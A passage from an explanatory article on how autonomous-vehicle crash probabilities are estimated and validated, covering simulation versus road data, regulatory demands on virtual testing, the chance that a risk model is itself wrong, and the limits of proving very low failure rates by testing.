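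The two rates are surprisingly close. The real contacts alone would have given only 3.0 per million miles, so including the simulated ones seems to have made the prediction more accurate. But the later cars drove in more cities with newer software, and the effects of these differences could have canceled out by chance. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), another Waymo paper, acknowledges that simulating what follows a takeover "introduces uncertainty".

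There is less to compare for serious crashes. Schwall and colleagues found eight events in which an airbag inflated or would have inflated, and a human driver's error contributed to all eight. Nobody appears to have checked a calculated probability of a fatal collision, or of anything near 10⁻⁹ per hour, against what later happened on the road.

Comparing two simulations is easier than comparing a simulation with road data, but it proves less. *TeraSim* (2025) gives 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* gives 3.01 × 10⁻³, or about one crash every 330 miles. The two figures differ by less than 40%, but neither can be checked against a comparable road record. The TeraSim test gave the planning software perfect information about nearby objects, so its crash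 rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

Waymo's check on its test scenarios has a similar weakness. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company reviewed collisions that simulation predicted would have happened if operators had not taken over, to see whether its scenarios covered them. This review can reveal a missing scenario only if a car has already encountered it on the road.

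### Where driving simulations go wrong

A simulation that leaves out some situations can miss a whole type of crash, which matters more than being a little too optimistic. The missing situations can be ordinary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* cites a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If so, a set of test scenarios containing only unusual events would leave out most crashes.

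Simulated traffic may also fail to react as people do. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) describes tuning a simulator until its vehicles keep the same time gaps, change lanes as often and cut in as often as real ones. A simulator can match all of these and still inaccurately simulate drivers who look up from their phones too late, because these moments barely affect the averages.

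*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes in which people first become aware of the danger and then respond. Of the methods tested, CrashSim came closest to the mix of crash types in real crashes, and it reproduced the way real drivers mostly respond by braking. These results make the generated crashes more believable, but they don't measure how often such crashes happen, because every comparison starts from a crash that has already occurred.

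Simulating only a sensor's typical performance causes a different error. Suppose a car must detect a stopped van at least 30 meters away to avoid hitting it, and its detection distance across approaches averages 60 meters with a standard deviation of 10 meters. In a simulation that always uses the average distance, the car never crashes. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the real car detects the van too late on about one approach in 740.

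Finally, exposure may change after release even if the simulator is accurate. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes a study of autonomous cars in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the company sent them to denser districts, and the human crash rate for their new mix of streets was over 30% above the county average. A prediction based on the test routes would have been too low for the commercial service.

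### What regulators ask of a simulation

In 2021, a United Nations body that harmonizes vehicle rules approved a regulation stating that an automated lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, warn that developers and authorities may interpret this requirement differently, and propose a way to quantify it.

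*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes an assessment in which analysts use traffic statistics to decide which scenarios are foreseeable within the system's operational design domain (ODD). If a human driver could have safely managed a foreseeable scenario, the automated system must do so too. The developer also has to show that the tested scenarios cover the ODD well.

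Each test is pass or fail, so passing them all doesn't establish a failure probability. Much depends on which scenarios analysts count as "foreseeable". Suppose they ignore any scenario that occurs less than once in 100 million hours. If a thousand such scenarios each occur once in a billion hours, a car will meet one of them every million hours on average. That is ten times the EU's indicative limit for the rate of deaths, although not every encounter would kill someone.

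The EU regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers that rely on virtual tests to show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people running it have suitable training, and whether it fits the vehicle's ODD. The International Organization for Standardization has published two-part guidelines, ISO/TS 21934, on methods of predicting safety before release.

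These demands are sensible, and a simulator that fails them shouldn't be trusted. A manufacturer can compare simulated and real braking on a test track hundreds of times, but it can't use such tests to check whether the simulator correctly predicts the frequency of an event that happens once in a billion hours. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo call the on-road record the "gold standard".

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

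Since calculations can contain mistakes, a calculated probability isn't quite the probability of the event. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, make this precise. Let X be the failure and A the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of failure if its argument is sound.

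Suppose a company calculates that its car causes a fatal crash with probability 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and that the probability would then be 10⁻⁴ per hour. The total is

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

which is a hundred times the company's figure. Almost all of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Improving the design until the model gives 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only 1%.

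| Chance that the model is wrong | Failure probability per hour if it is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |

The nuclear record shows the same effect. The observed rate was one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, and the predicted rate was one in 20,000. The difference, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, is roughly the rate of core melts from causes the study missed. If engineers had perfected every part the study covered, and the calculated rate had been 10⁻⁹, the missed causes would still have been there and the prediction would have been too low by a factor of 150,000 instead of four. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the factors of three to ten from rockets and reactors to a calculated 10⁻⁹.

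Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an extremely small calculated probability should raise the estimate, because although the true probability could be lower, practically any value other than the calculated one is higher. They accept that the correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

### Where the two extra numbers come from

Ord and colleagues use records of human error to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed. One analysis of biomedical research, adjusted for how closely journals scrutinize their papers, estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes. Based on such figures, Ord and colleagues consider one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the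 chance of error in a simple calculation.

"Probing the Improbable" suggests asking three things about an estimate: whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculation is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight.

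An error rate of one in 1,000 looks far too low for driving models. Popov and colleagues' published transition rates and Gyllenhammar and colleagues' formula for combining levels both appear to contain mistakes, and these are two of only a few dozen studies. Every driving model is also wrong in some respect, so what matters is how often the errors are large enough to affect the probability claimed. A model can be accurate enough to support a probability of 10⁻⁴ but not one of 10⁻⁹.

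The probability of failure when the model is wrong is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" for their own main example, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. An earlier case shows the difficulty. Physicists had estimated a chance below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year that another particle accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, would destroy the Earth. Five years after the machine started, Tegmark and Bostrom published a flaw in the argument, which had about 30 steps. Nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected estimate was lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. As far as anyone knows, the machine was safe even though the original argument was unsound.

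The calculation rests on two guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that such rough numbers, drawn from experts' qualitative judgment, are unavoidable whenever people have to make a choice. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that the model has no chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small can describe the physics within an argument, but not how reliable the argument is.

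Extremely small probabilities can be reliable. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires getting probabilities below one in a million right. These probabilities are easier to trust because a lottery's mechanism is simple and people have checked it many times.

For a car, evidence can shrink both numbers. A separate team could build a second model, which helps to the extent that it doesn't share the first team's mistakes. Test driving helps most in ruling out the highest failure rates. A car that failed once in 10,000 hours would have about ten failures in 100,000 hours, so driving that long without a failure would nearly rule out that rate, but would do little to rule out a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

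### The smallest rate that testing can confirm

Two papers from 1993 set out how far testing can go when there is no trustworthy model. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t hours without failing. If the analyst had no idea of the failure rate beforehand and considered all rates equally likely, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

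t/(t + s)

After a program has run for a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is only 50%. To show that its failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, it would have to run without failure for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also concluded that such testing would take too long, in a NASA paper that questioned whether separately written programs fail independently.

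Car fleets are much larger than the test programs discussed in that work. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a fatal crash. About 3,400 cars running day and night could accumulate those hours in a year, but they would have to drive among the public.

### Comparing designs instead

A model can show which of two designs is safer even if both of its probabilities are wrong, as long as the error affects both designs in the same way. If a simulator underestimates every crash probability by a factor of three, the ratio between the two designs' crash probabilities is still correct.

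A model that omits a cause of crashes can exaggerate the relative difference between two designs, because the omitted cause adds to the true rates of both. Suppose the model gives 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour for one design and 10⁻⁹ for another, but misses a cause that adds 10⁻⁷ to each. The true rates are 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, so the second design's rate is about 8% lower, not 90%. If the second design also has an omitted cause of its own, as a second sensor with its own false alarms might, it can even crash more often than the first.

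Comparisons with human drivers are even less reliable when the car's crash rate comes from a simulator and the human rate from crash reports, because the two rates then share no errors that would cancel in the ratio. Autoware's estimated crash rate is about 2,000 times the human rate in *TeraSim* and about 1,000 times in the later Autoware test. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from the human rates, which differ more than the simulated ones do.

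Waymo gets around this by running a model of an attentive human driver through the same simulated scenarios as its software, but the human model's results still depend partly on how the software drives. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes a release in which the car slowed down in situations where the previous version had driven past. The new behavior was more cautious, but the number of simulated contacts rose. The change also affected when the simulated human began to take evasive action, so the benchmark changed too.
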